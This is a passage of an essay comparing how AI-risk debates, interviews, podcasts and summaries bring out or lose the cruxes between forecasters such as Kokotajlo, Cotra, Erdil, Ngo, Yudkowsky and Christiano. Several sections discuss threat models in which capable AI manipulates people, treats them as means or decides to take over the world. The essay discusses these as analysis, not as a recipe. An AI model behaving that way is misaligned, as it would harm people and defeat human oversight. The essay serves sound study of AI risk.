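When Kokotajlo asked for a concrete future, Erdil described one in which AI companies each earned perhaps $30 billion a year after ten years and an AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad within five. The AI industry would look like the technology industry of 2023, valuable but not transformative. AI would help engineers a great deal, but it would lose track of long chains of thought, struggle to debug complicated code and have poor judgement about which research to pursue. Kokotajlo asked why fixing these faults should take 30 years after 2030 rather than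 three or 300. Erdil said his median essentially reflected the odds he would intuitively accept in a bet. He gave a one-in-five chance that fixing them would take more than 175 years.

### A crux that only two of them shared

The discussion then turned to transfer, the ability to use what you learned in one setting in a very different one. Cotra used Yudkowsky's example of humans leaving the savannah, and thought the language models of 2023 had nothing comparable. GPT-3 had impressed people by learning to translate from a few examples, but it had already learned English and French and only had to recognize that the task was translation.

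Cotra proposed a test in which developers train an AI on some kinds of video game and then give it a kind it has never seen, such as a first-person shooter. Erdil said that if the AI became decent after the equivalent of an hour's play, he would probably move substantially towards her view. Cotra would also have shortened her forecast, but Kokotajlo's forecast did not depend on whether skills transferred in this way.

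Habryka's summary, which all three endorsed, called improvement in transfer a relevant crux for Erdil and Cotra. It isn't a double crux, since neither expected transfer to improve greatly within a few years. They disagreed about whether AI needs better transfer to automate AI research. Cotra thought it didn't, and compared the likely systems to grizzly bears, which are born with an instinct for catching salmon. An AI could have equally specialised instincts for programming and be poor at learning anything else. Erdil expected the gaps in such an AI's abilities to keep it from taking over the whole job. Whether AI research can be automated without better transfer is closer to a double crux, and researchers can test it by giving AIs more and more of the work.

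### Six stages to superintelligence

Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a very fast scenario and asked the others how confident they would be at each stage that AGI would arrive by 2027. He later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment, about a year faster than his median forecast.

| Stage and its date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
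| 1. A better model than GPT-4 can operate a computer (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. It becomes a popular general assistant (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A larger model plays some new games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Millions treat AI as a co-worker, and researchers at AI laboratories are about twice as productive (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does almost all the research at its own company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
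| 6. Superintelligent AGI exists (late 2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil agreed fairly well about how strong the evidence would be, and most of the gap between them was there before the scenario began. Their answers look furthest apart at stage 4, but when converted to odds, they rise by similar factors. Kokotajlo's odds rise ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1, Cotra's twelvefold, and Erdil's about sevenfold.

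Erdil's large shift at stage 5 came partly from how he read its description. The shift surprised Cotra, who could imagine an AI that automated research without being able to do everything else. Erdil had taken the description to mean that AI could do almost all the work of running a laboratory, which he would already call AGI. If AI did only the research, he might hardly shift.

A few days after the conversation, Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed over dinner on another test, which Kokotajlo described in the comments on *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't program but has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He thought AI would probably be able to build most of them for him within four years, while Erdil thought it probably wouldn't be able to within 15. If AI could do this by late 2027, Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's position, and otherwise Kokotajlo would move towards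 Erdil's. This is a better test than the scenario because it concerns one person's work, and Kokotajlo will know when he no longer needs an engineer to build his experiments.

### What has happened since

Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reviewed the dialogue and concluded that most of its arguments were still open. Kokotajlo's expectations for 2024 looked somewhat too aggressive, but progress was well ahead of Erdil's median scenario. OpenAI had earned $4 billion in 2024 and, on past trends, would reach about $30 billion in 2026, seven years earlier than in that scenario. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, less than two years after the dialogue, whereas Erdil had allowed five years.

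Cotra replied that her own timeline had shortened substantially, mainly because AI agents had improved almost twice as fast as she expected at tasks that take people a few hours. But she had overestimated progress on assistants. She had expected one that could reliably book flights and restaurants to arrive before agents could do hour-long programming tasks, and she still didn't find one useful. She wrote that she would have agreed with Kokotajlo if both had arrived. He thought the missing assistants mattered little because he had expected useful ones only a year or two before superintelligence.

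Erdil lowered his median estimate from 40 years to 30. Revenue and mathematical ability had grown two or three times as fast as he expected, but he thought AI's ability to stay coherent and act independently over long periods was only roughly on trend. He had always considered those abilities the obstacle, so a modest change was consistent with his view.

Kokotajlo's forecast was still 2027 in early 2025. He later wrote that the world had reached roughly stage 4 of his scenario, a few months late. By his 2023 figures, that should have made him about 90% confident of AGI by 2027. But according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he had moved his median for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Apparently, he had either come to see the early stages as weaker evidence than he first thought or judged the match with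 stage 4 too generously. During the dialogue, another participant had warned that the stages were too vague for anyone to say confidently whether they had happened.

Forecasts continued to shorten in 2026. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* reported that Cotra, who by then worked at METR, which measures what AI agents can do, had decided that her predictions from a month earlier were too slow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Forecasts have moved towards Kokotajlo's 2023 position, but his original date still looks early even by his own later forecasts.

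The dialogue also led Kokotajlo and others to run sessions in which people wrote out the future they thought most likely. Participants found the writing more valuable than the discussion afterwards, so later sessions mostly dropped the discussion. Kokotajlo then led the writing of *AI 2027*. Its timeline was close to his median forecast when the work began, as his co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026).

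### Other uses of the format

*Announcing Dialogues* linked to five finished examples, all of which included LessWrong staff. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa talked with Peter Barnett, Vivek Hebbar, Jeremy Gillen and two members of the LessWrong team about doing research at MIRI. MIRI's public debates had mostly featured its leaders, so it was unusual to hear from other researchers. Another example was an interview with Joseph Bloom about choosing alignment over biology.

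The announcement also invited readers to list subjects they wanted to discuss. Habryka listed the question of whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safety commitments for developing more capable models, had much substance. He liked some of the commitments, but thought the document bound Anthropic to little and seemed designed to placate critics. He would have preferred a policy that directly addressed when to stop building more capable systems. He had little experience of governing large organisations, and allowed that people who do so might have to write that abstractly.

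Habryka also thought alignment research had stayed at the same pace or slowed over the previous two or three years, and couldn't tell what people meant when they said it had sped up. A user who offered him a dialogue considered almost all recent findings a distraction, because they concerned minds below the human level. Shah and Yudkowsky had also disagreed about how much such findings matter.

### Complaints and replies

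Several readers of the announcement disliked having only one thread. If someone makes four points, their partner has to answer all four at length or drop some. One reader proposed letting a conversation split into branches. Another pointed out that people often want to answer several branches at once, so the branches would have to rejoin. A third thought that without branching the feature was little more than a chat app with a publish button, and considered writing the code. *AI Timelines* supports the complaint to some extent. Its participants often had to quote long passages to show what they were answering, and they set several topics aside to keep the conversation focused.

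Another reader argued that dialogues earned too little karma, the site's measure of approval, for the effort they took, and suggested letting people vote on individual replies. Someone who had written several dialogues replied that each had taken much less time than almost any of their ordinary posts. The critic looked at those dialogues, found that they had earned more karma than the ones the critic had seen before, and withdrew the objection, but suspected that arguing came more easily to some people than to others.

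Some users criticized the matching tool. Two were happy to talk to almost anyone who brought a topic but had none to propose, so they didn't want to tick any names and asked for separate levels of interest. Another thought an anonymous notification was more annoying than a direct message, and someone else asked why the tool started with people instead of topics. The developers and one critic also disagreed about privacy, because a user who had upvoted very few people might guess who had ticked them. The developers answered that notifications went out only weekly and that the page did not rank the people who had ticked a user any higher. They were not willing to spend a small team's time defending such minor secrets against a determined attacker. The critic thought users should make that decision for themselves.

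The harshest comments were about the dialogues the feature produced. In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, a feedback thread from December 2023, one user found dialogues "generally low-quality to read" and said the good ones were more like interviews. Another called most of them "meh", and a third complained that the site kept suggesting partners even after they had turned off notifications. Others called dialogues a great feature or had enjoyed some of them. The commenters chose to answer a request for feedback, and some had never read a dialogue.

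### How much people used it

The LessWrong team had run only about ten dialogues when it announced the feature. In a survey of users around the end of 2023, about one in five knew how to start a dialogue, although the button was directly below the one for a new post. By March 2024 the button was harder to find, because users had to go to another person's profile to start a dialogue. A later comment directed them to a separate page.

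The number of dialogues published each year is hard to establish. LessWrong's tag page, *Dialogue (format)*, lists mostly fictional conversations by single authors. It includes a few real dialogues from the feature's first months, such as an October 2023 discussion of interpretability, but omits *AI Timelines*. The less prominent button suggests that use may well have fallen after that first winter, but the tag page is too incomplete to confirm this. Old dialogues remain on the site, and new posts were still linking to *AI Timelines* in March 2026. It is less clear whether users can still start new dialogues.

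## What do interviews and live debates bring out that writing does not?

One critic of LessWrong's dialogues thought the good ones were more like interviews. An interviewer usually has less to defend than an opponent, and can keep asking about a claim until the answer is clear. The discussion between Ngo and Yudkowsky had only a moderator, Soares, who agreed with one of them.

### Filan questions Ngo

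In March 2022, six months after that debate, Daniel Filan interviewed Ngo about it on AXRP, a podcast about research on the risk that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. In the episode, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo said that he and Yudkowsky agreed much more than readers of the debate might expect. He accepted that an intelligent system reaches its goals by working out intermediate steps. Alignment requires the system to make an exception for people, so that manipulating them is never one of those steps. Ngo thought Yudkowsky was right that this exception becomes increasingly unnatural as a system becomes more capable.

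Ngo disagreed about when this becomes a serious problem. He didn't see why claims about the limit of intelligence should hold for AIs only somewhat better than humans at research. Filan summarised Ngo's view as being that the exception is very hard to maintain in the limit, but that near the human level "we can still do it and it'll be fine", and Ngo agreed. The same disagreement appears throughout the 2021 logs, mixed with arguments about lasers, time machines and governments. Yudkowsky wasn't present, so the interview is evidence only of Ngo's side.

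Ngo told Yudkowsky that AIs need not share the desire for power that humans evolved. He later added, in talking to Filan, that humans have no special talent for mathematics or alignment research, so AIs might surpass people at this useful work before they surpass them at seeking power.

Filan then asked why anyone should feel comforted if slightly superhuman AI is safe but the next kind kills everyone. Ngo repeated his hope from 2021 that the earlier AIs would help with alignment research and alarm governments. He compared the controls governments might need to the monitoring of uranium enrichment, but he couldn't point to a specific proposal he thought would work.

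A few questions from Filan led Ngo from his main claim to the part of it he couldn't yet support. Filan argued that to do good safety research, an AI must reason well about consequences and know enough about people to tell what counts as safe, and that those two abilities might be all it needs to start treating people as means. Ngo agreed that this was a reason not to hand an AI the whole problem and wait for a solution, but he saw no proof that closer supervision or a better understanding of the systems would fail.

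Ngo also criticised people on his own side, which he'd had little reason to do in front of Yudkowsky. He compared MIRI's approach to designing a train by asking what happens near the speed of light. But he thought many researchers who work with machine learning made the opposite mistake, and proposed schemes that move the pressure towards bad goals without removing it. His examples included CIRL, the design that Shah had raised with Yudkowsky, which makes an AI uncertain about what people want but doesn't explain what makes it care about that.

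Filan asked Ngo what he had learned from the debate. Ngo said that he, Shah and others had tried hard to find Yudkowsky's precise argument about utility functions, which are mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants. He now thought that there was no precise argument, and that Yudkowsky was using utility functions to point towards a theory nobody had worked out yet.

### Four optimists and their numbers

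In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed several researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety, including Christiano, Shah, Hanson and the AI researcher Adam Gleave. Shah summarised these four interviews, including his own, in his Alignment Newsletter, and found that the four shared three reasons for optimism. None of them was convinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk, and they thought sudden jumps in capability fairly unlikely. They expected safety problems to become easier once people had more evidence about powerful AI. They also expected AI researchers to fix the problems that this evidence revealed.

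The third reason, and to some extent the second, depends on how institutions behave, which alignment researchers have no special training to predict. AI Impacts had also chosen its interviewees for their optimism, so their agreement is weak evidence that optimism is correct.

| Interviewee | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | about 10% | Share of the future's expected value lost through failure to align AI |
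| Shah | about 90% | Chance that AI causes no existential catastrophe, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future |
| Shah | about 70% | Chance of doom if takeoff is discontinuous |
| Gleave | about 10% | Chance that alignment is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view |

Hanson's summary contains no probability of disaster. He expected AI to take something like centuries, and thought that roughly a hundred people should pay attention to its risks in the meantime.

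Shah's two figures show how much his optimism depended on gradualism, which he called his biggest disagreement with the pessimists. He said another likely crux was whether AI researchers would solve safety problems or only patch them. Nobody from MIRI took part to say whether these were cruxes for the other side.

Christiano explained his 10% in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* by listing "saving throws", ways in which things could still turn out well. There may be no serious problem. If there is one, people may cope with it just by trying, or work out a solution on paper in advance, or refuse to build the dangerous systems. He put the odds that a serious problem exists at about two to one, and the chance of a solution on paper at one in three or better. Suppose, for illustration, that the other two saving throws each have an even chance of working. If all four are independent,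 the chance that every one fails is

2/3 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/2 ≈ 11%

Christiano knew that the failures weren't independent. A society that fails to solve the problem is also more likely to fail to coordinate, which raises the risk. But a little success in one area can make up for weakness in another, which lowers the risk. He warned the interviewers that his numbers were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if they asked again.

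Christiano also argued that very few things can each destroy 10% of the future's value, because otherwise no value would be left. A reader of the newsletter objected that the world could face many such threats and still have a very small positive expected value. The objection seems right to me. Christiano's argument will persuade only people who already think the future is likely to go fairly well.

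The most useful exchange began when one of the interviewers, Ronny Fernandez, asked how Christiano would react if aligning AI built with existing methods turned out to be nearly impossible. Christiano said it would depend on how people found out. Fernandez asked why it mattered so much whether someone could explain the difficulty to others. Christiano answered that people don't want to build an AI that will destroy what they value, so the clearer the case against building it, the more likely they are to hold back.

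This led Christiano to disagree with MIRI about how strong the existing evidence was. As he understood it, MIRI thought people already had enough evidence that alignment was very hard, so their failure to be persuaded was a bad sign for the future. Christiano wasn't persuaded himself, so other people's doubts didn't worry him, and he expected clearer evidence to appear if the problem really was that hard. He said he might become almost as pessimistic as MIRI if he believed both that the problem was insoluble and that nobody would ever have better evidence of this.

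### A podcast and a written reply

In February 2023 Yudkowsky presented his case to a lay audience on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope answered the interview claim by claim in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). Pope put the chance of doom at around 5%.

One of the claims was about AI's rapid progress in Go, which Yudkowsky had also discussed with Christiano. On the podcast he added that this progress had happened without an AI that improves itself or "gets smarter as you run it", which suggested that progress could be even faster once such AIs existed. Pope objected that models do get smarter as developers train them, and also get better at learning from new data.

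Yudkowsky commented that Pope had completely misunderstood him, and that he had meant GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody uses it. Pope added this correction to his post and explained why he still disagreed. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself Go, learned only between games, but DeepMind could have programmed it to learn after every move. OpenAI could similarly update a model during a conversation, though this would cost more and would let users corrupt the model with bad data. Other researchers had already built systems that learn continuously, and these were not massively more efficient. Pope therefore did not expect removing this limitation to cause sudden progress.

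Pope's second answer is reasonable for the methods of 2023, though it doesn't rule out a much better method of continuous learning. Unlike his first, it addresses what Yudkowsky meant. If Pope had been in the studio, he could have asked what "as you run it" referred to, and they could have avoided the first exchange.

Pope's longest objection was to the comparison between AI training and evolution, which Yudkowsky had also used with Ngo. Yudkowsky's example on the podcast was that humans evolved to want things like honey and cooked gazelle, but came to love ice cream, which did not exist when those tastes evolved. Pope replied that evolution shaped our genes, which set up how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and that each person then learns to like ice cream by eating and enjoying it.

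According to Pope, ancient and modern humans are therefore like two AIs trained separately on different data. Their different tastes in food are unsurprising and reveal little about whether a single AI will keep behaving well after training. He concluded that developers should avoid rewarding AIs for bad actions, but admitted that this wouldn't be easy. That difficulty is a large part of Yudkowsky's case, since he expects AIs to do harmful things that their overseers can't recognise as harmful.

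In the comments, Yudkowsky was surprised that anyone would choose to answer an unrehearsed podcast, and suggested picking an item from *AGI Ruin* instead. Pope had already done so, in a post about the item on evolution. In seven months, that post had attracted less than 5% as many comments as his reply to the podcast received in a day. The podcast was a worse statement of Yudkowsky's views, but objections to it reached far more readers.

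### Debates before an audience

On 22 June 2023, the Canadian series Munk Debates held a debate on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% had changed their opinions by the end, while the blog Global Nerdy reported a 4% gain for the opponents. LeCun and Mitchell won because they gained votes, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them. The 2011 debate at Jane Street also ended with a small shift towards the less alarmed side.

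Neither side at the Munk Debate named a crux. LeCun thought people would solve the safety problems, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the danger so that they would solve them. Mitchell thought dangerous AI was not coming in the foreseeable future and that talking about it distracted people from present harms. But LeCun thought human-level AI might be only 5 to 20 years away. He and Mitchell therefore opposed the motion for quite different reasons, and we can't tell from the vote which of them persuaded anybody.

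Kokotajlo and Narayanan got further in June 2025, on Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* They had appeared together before on Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), whose hosts looked for common ground without trying to force agreement. On Bankless, Kokotajlo asked early on where Narayanan's expectations first diverged from *AI 2027*. Narayanan said the world in 2027 would look more or less as it did in 2025. Kokotajlo replied that his scenario showed much the same, because the dramatic changes of 2027 happen inside AI companies and reach the wider economy only in 2028.

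They then found that they meant different things by "superintelligence". Narayanan argued that most tasks are more like writing than chess. Faster thinking will win more chess games, but there is a limit to how persuasive text can be, so AI might be only slightly better than the best human writers. Kokotajlo said that slightly better was enough for his definition, as long as it was true of every important task. He compared a million such AIs to an alien species that had landed on Earth and doubled its population every six months. Narayanan answered that people could choose not to give AIs that much freedom and control over resources.

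They also disagreed about how much a faster worker speeds up everything else. Kokotajlo pointed out that SpaceX seemed to make progress about five times as fast as Boeing, and expected superintelligences to beat SpaceX by a similar margin. Narayanan answered that even a very fast surgeon makes little difference if the hospital's other steps stay slow. For example, if an operation takes a tenth of the time a patient spends in hospital, making it instantaneous would let the hospital treat patients only about 11% faster.

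About 35 minutes into the debate, one of the hosts said he was still struggling to see where Kokotajlo and Narayanan disagreed, and suggested a metaphor about a demon in Pandora's box. Kokotajlo said more simply that Narayanan didn't expect superintelligence that soon and, separately, didn't think it would transform the economy that fast if it came. Narayanan agreed.

Kokotajlo later named another crux, whether companies would be careful about giving AI control. Narayanan had mentioned Air Canada, which a court held responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, and he expected such liability to force companies to develop safe ways of using AI. He then restated the crux as whether a business can supervise its AIs adequately without losing out to competitors. Kokotajlo expected huge profits and the fear of China to overwhelm companies' caution.

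Timing came close to being a double crux, because Kokotajlo and Narayanan each named a change in the timetable that would move him towards the other's view. Kokotajlo said he would be much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away. Narayanan conceded that if AI's capabilities accelerated massively and research on controlling it did not, "we're in a bad place". In a later joint statement in Asterisk, members of both camps avoided the trouble over terminology by defining "strong AGI" before they tried to agree on anything about it.

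In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*, a live debate at the LessOnline conference in Berkeley in June 2026, the podcaster Liron Shapira argued that AI would probably drive humanity extinct. He gave three reasons before anyone challenged him: godlike AI is coming soon, people won't align the first such systems, and the outcome will be lethal even if they do. Challengers then took turns disputing these claims, and the audience voted on when to replace each challenger.

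As Shapira stated them, the claims about alignment and about the lethal outcome can't both be cruxes. A challenger who proved that developers would align the first systems would still have to answer the claim that aligned systems lead to disaster, and one who refuted that claim would still face the possibility that nobody aligns the first systems. Only refuting the claim that godlike AI is coming soon would defeat the whole argument by itself. The format made Shapira's reasons easy to attack, but a challenger could do well without saying what would change their own mind.

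An event at Harvard in March 2026 was closer to an interview than a debate. Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and people in AI safety. One was that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human data. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in surveys before and after the event.

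On average, these listeners raised their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to appreciate objections like the one about language models, but two people are too few to support much of an explanation. The shift among newcomers is clearer. They had just heard from one committed advocate and a questioner who was not there to defend the opposite view. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

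### Time, pressure and transcripts

The main advantage of speech is that people can ask follow-up questions, but these have to be answered on the spot. Kokotajlo asked Narayanan to describe, right away, the alternative to *AI 2027* he would write if he had a year. Narayanan described how software engineers' work might change and said it was hard to give an overall scenario for the world. Christiano tried to work out in his head how much would be left after a hundred successive 10% losses. He guessed a thousandth, but he wasn't sure and said he was bad at arithmetic; the correct answer is about one part in 38,000. Filan told Ngo that the researcher Andrew Critch had written a particular argument about AIs interacting with one another, but later added a note to the transcript saying that no such piece seemed to exist.

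An audience adds pressure to be entertaining. Kokotajlo and Kapoor debated in San Francisco in June 2026 on Hard Fork, a technology podcast, and the programme also included a dancing robot. The show's description contrasts a forecast of gradual spread with one of unprecedented acceleration, but doesn't identify the crux of the disagreement. Speaking in public can also make people more candid. On Bankless, Narayanan suggested that *AI 2027* might encourage the arms race it warned about. Kokotajlo said this was his number one concern about the scenario and that he was not entirely confident he had made the right choice.

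Spoken arguments are also harder to find again. The Dwarkesh Podcast's April 2023 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky lasts four hours. Its host directs listeners who want "the crux of the conversation" to a stretch of nearly 70 minutes, starting more than two and a half hours in. AXRP and AI Impacts made their interviews much easier to use by publishing edited transcripts with headings or summaries.

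Transcripts take work, and bad ones can mislead. The first transcript of Yudkowsky's question-and-answer session after the 2023 Bankless interview had so many errors that Bensinger doubted it was very useful. According to the comments on *Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, correcting the words the software misheard had already taken more than eight hours.

Even an accurate transcript may leave a speaker's meaning unclear. In the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said it would be surprising if a mistake about a new rocket made it fly twice as high on half the fuel. Pope thought this was fair if Yudkowsky meant a mistake by the optimists building the rocket. But if Yudkowsky meant his own mistakes, Pope thought the argument was backwards, because a critic who finds an error in his case against a rocket should become more hopeful that it will fly. The two readings depend on where one sentence ends,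 and Pope noticed the second only after typing out the passage.

Bankless made a worse mistake in its transcript of the 2025 debate by swapping Kokotajlo's and Narayanan's names on most of their remarks. A reader who copies a quotation without checking the recording will probably attribute it to the wrong man.

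## What do summaries and maps of a debate keep, and what do they lose?

In the question session that closed the MIRI conversations, a reader noted that they ran to 198,846 words by LessWrong's count and asked whether anyone was investing in a summary. Reading them all at 240 words a minute would take almost 14 hours. Bensinger answered in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* that he didn't plan to write a summary. He was keen for others to try, but hoped they would cover part of the material in depth and explain what they objected to and what had changed their minds, which he thought would be more useful than a complete but shallow summary.

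Bensinger had already written a few lines about each log for MIRI's index page, which he called "extremely cursory". For the first debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, he included Yudkowsky's argument and Soares's laser analogy, but none of Ngo's replies. He also wrote that, in Christiano's view, "we already essentially have AGI tech (e.g., GPT-3)" and only need to scale it up. But Christiano's test for slow takeoff, which is based on how fast world output doubles, doesn't depend on any such claim. Someone who read only the index would get a fair idea of why Yudkowsky was worried, but not of why other people weren't.

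### Putting a debate in a new order

The simplest way to make a long debate easier to follow is to rearrange it. Kaj Sotala's summary of the 2008 debate, printed in MIRI's ebook, groups the arguments by topic so that readers can compare Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views on each one. But readers can no longer see who was answering what, or that Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's case before hearing all of it.

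Shah rearranged the takeoff debate more drastically. In the Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #171* (2022), he explained that Christiano and Yudkowsky seemed to be mostly talking past each other, so he summarised their views separately and left out the passages where they tried to answer one another. He listed five ideas behind the discontinuous view, such as that a machine with 19 of its 20 parts may have little effect until somebody adds the last one, and four behind the continuous view, such as that a measure many people are working hard to improve tends to improve smoothly.

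Shah found that he believed all nine ideas to some degree, and he wasn't sure that either man would strongly disagree with any of them. He concluded that the two men must disagree about something they hadn't yet made explicit. This finding is useful, but it partly reflects his leaving out their long arguments about which ideas apply to AI, for instance whether the crucial research would happen in a crowded field or a neglected one. What remains is mostly general principles that both sides can accept.

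Scott Alexander also combined several blog posts and chat logs when he wrote about the takeoff debate on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and told readers he would present it "as if it all happened at once". Many of his readers would never open the logs, so he made up examples. To explain Yudkowsky's view, he imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year. The jump from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while the jump from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress hasn't changed.

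To explain Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, Alexander imagined a company that had forgotten to create a sales department. When it finally opens one, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions of units. Only a company that had ignored profit for years could make such a leap. Christiano had similarly argued that humans could leap ahead of chimpanzees in technology because evolution had not been selecting for it.

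Examples like these spread because they are easier to remember than the original arguments. The sales department example appeared again a few months later, credited to Alexander, in an entry for a distillation competition at UC Berkeley. Alexander's essay had inspired the entrant and provided background, but the entry summarised a different log, a multi-day discussion of technology forecasting. It sorts the discussion into lessons from history, from startups and from differences between people, a division the entrant admitted was a little artificial.

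The entrant also included evidence that readers of the log could easily miss. AI Impacts had studied 38 technological trends and found ten large, well-supported jumps, but it had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so its results are weak evidence of how common jumps are. In the comments below the log, a reader tried to estimate the frequency properly and got 24%. Shah replied that the figure for AI might be as low as 5%, partly because people had already worked on AI for 60 years and nothing in its future resembled the new physics behind the atomic bomb.

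The entry contains almost no mathematics, and this caused confusion in the comments. One reader tried to explain why self-improvement might fizzle out. If an AI makes research 10% better, they wrote, its intelligence might go from 10 to 11, then to 11.1 and 11.11. Another reader answered that 10% growth gives 10, 11, 12.1 and 13.31, which never levels off, and the first reader admitted to being wrong. But the first reader's example was a good one, because both sequences make sense. Each gain is a tenth of the previous gain in the first sequence, and a tenth of the total in the second. The first sequence follows the same pattern as Yudkowsky's 2008 example of a compiler that runs on its own code.

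The closest thing to what Bensinger wanted may be a table on Issa Rice's personal wiki, which has one column for summaries and another for Rice's reactions. Rice found the second Ngo debate frustrating because too much of it was about general principles and Ngo rarely stated his own opinions. Ngo's later statement of his views seemed meandering to Rice, who tried to work out the argument behind it. In Rice's reconstruction, AGI will be hard to build, which gives people time, and meanwhile limited AIs will misbehave alarmingly enough to persuade the United States and China to stop AI progress outside a joint project.

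Rice labelled this as reading between the lines. It is easier to follow than Ngo's original, but it leaves out Ngo's doubts about governments, so it sounds more hopeful than he did. When a summariser fills in missing steps in an argument, readers may overestimate how confident its author was.

### One claim in four versions

Ngo's idea that limited AI could do useful alignment research appears in the original log, Shah's draft and published summaries, and an essay by Alexander. The emails in which Ngo and Yudkowsky corrected Shah's draft are also public, so readers can see what changed at each step and sometimes why.

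In the log, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the idea fairly tentatively. Ngo was willing to suppose that, above some level of intelligence, AIs would need the deep problem-solving patterns that Yudkowsky feared. But he thought there was probably a lot of space between the human level and that one, and if so, people could build AIs that helped with alignment before they built any that would decide to take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that alignment research would require more dangerous abilities than designing molecular machines would. When Ngo summarised his own view three days later, he was bolder and called it "likely" that AIs would be strongly superhuman at tasks like alignment research before they were strongly superhuman at seeking power.

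Shah emailed his draft to Ngo and Yudkowsky on 6 November. In the draft, as *Shah and Yudkowsky* shows, Ngo suggests that people might use "narrow AI systems" to save the world, for example by having them do better alignment research. He adds that narrow AI could save the world but couldn't destroy it, because humans would carry out only the good plans. Yudkowsky replies that this is plausible but unlikely, since narrow AI will probably never get good enough to do alignment research better than humans.

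Neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky accepted this. Ngo wanted to drop the word "narrow", because he was talking about any AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency, which could include a very general system that only answered questions. He also rejected the claim that narrow AI couldn't destroy the world, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use it in ways that might. Yudkowsky wrote that the idea was "just not plausible". He thought an AI that did better alignment research would be dangerous however narrowly it went about the work, because the work itself was so powerful.

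Shah had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had described the idea in a shared document as one of the more plausible miracles. Shah guessed the point was that it would still be a miracle. Ngo couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky was rejecting the argument or Shah's account of it. Yudkowsky said he was rejecting the argument, and that he wouldn't presume to judge whether Shah had described Ngo's position correctly.

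The published newsletter uses Ngo's broader description and omits the claim that narrow AI can't destroy the world. It also gives Yudkowsky a different and more confident argument. In the draft, his answer is that a narrow AI would probably fail at the job, which leaves open what happens if it succeeds. In the newsletter, his answer is that any AI that helps enough to make a difference, narrow or not, is "almost certainly already dangerous".

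Alexander's essay *Practically-a-book review* came out on 18 January 2022, five days before the podcast edition of Shah's newsletter and more than a month before MIRI released the emails. Alexander (2022) treated Ngo's side as largely a restatement of an argument by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler. Drexler had distinguished tool AIs, which do one specific thing very well, from agent AIs, which make plans to achieve goals. According to Alexander, the debate was mainly about whether tools could keep improving forever without becoming agents, and Ngo was hopeful that they could.

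| Version | What Ngo suggests | How Yudkowsky answers |
|---|---|---|
| Log, September 2021 | AIs somewhat above the human level could help solve alignment before any AI would decide to take over | Alignment research needs more dangerous abilities than designing molecular machines |
| Shah's draft, November 2021 | Narrow AI might do better alignment research, and can't destroy the world | Plausible but unlikely, because narrow AI probably won't get that good |
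| Shah's newsletter, January 2022 | AI without world-destroying intelligence and agency might do better alignment research | AI that helps enough to matter is almost certainly already dangerous |
| Alexander's essay, January 2022 | Tool AI might become very powerful without becoming an agent | Training a powerful enough tool could turn it into an agent |

Alexander's version brings back the narrowness Ngo had asked Shah to remove two months earlier. It also overstates Ngo's claim. Ngo needed tools to stay safe only long enough to help with alignment, not forever. Yudkowsky might have objected too, since he had told Shah that when people got stuck on the word "agent", he tried to talk without it.

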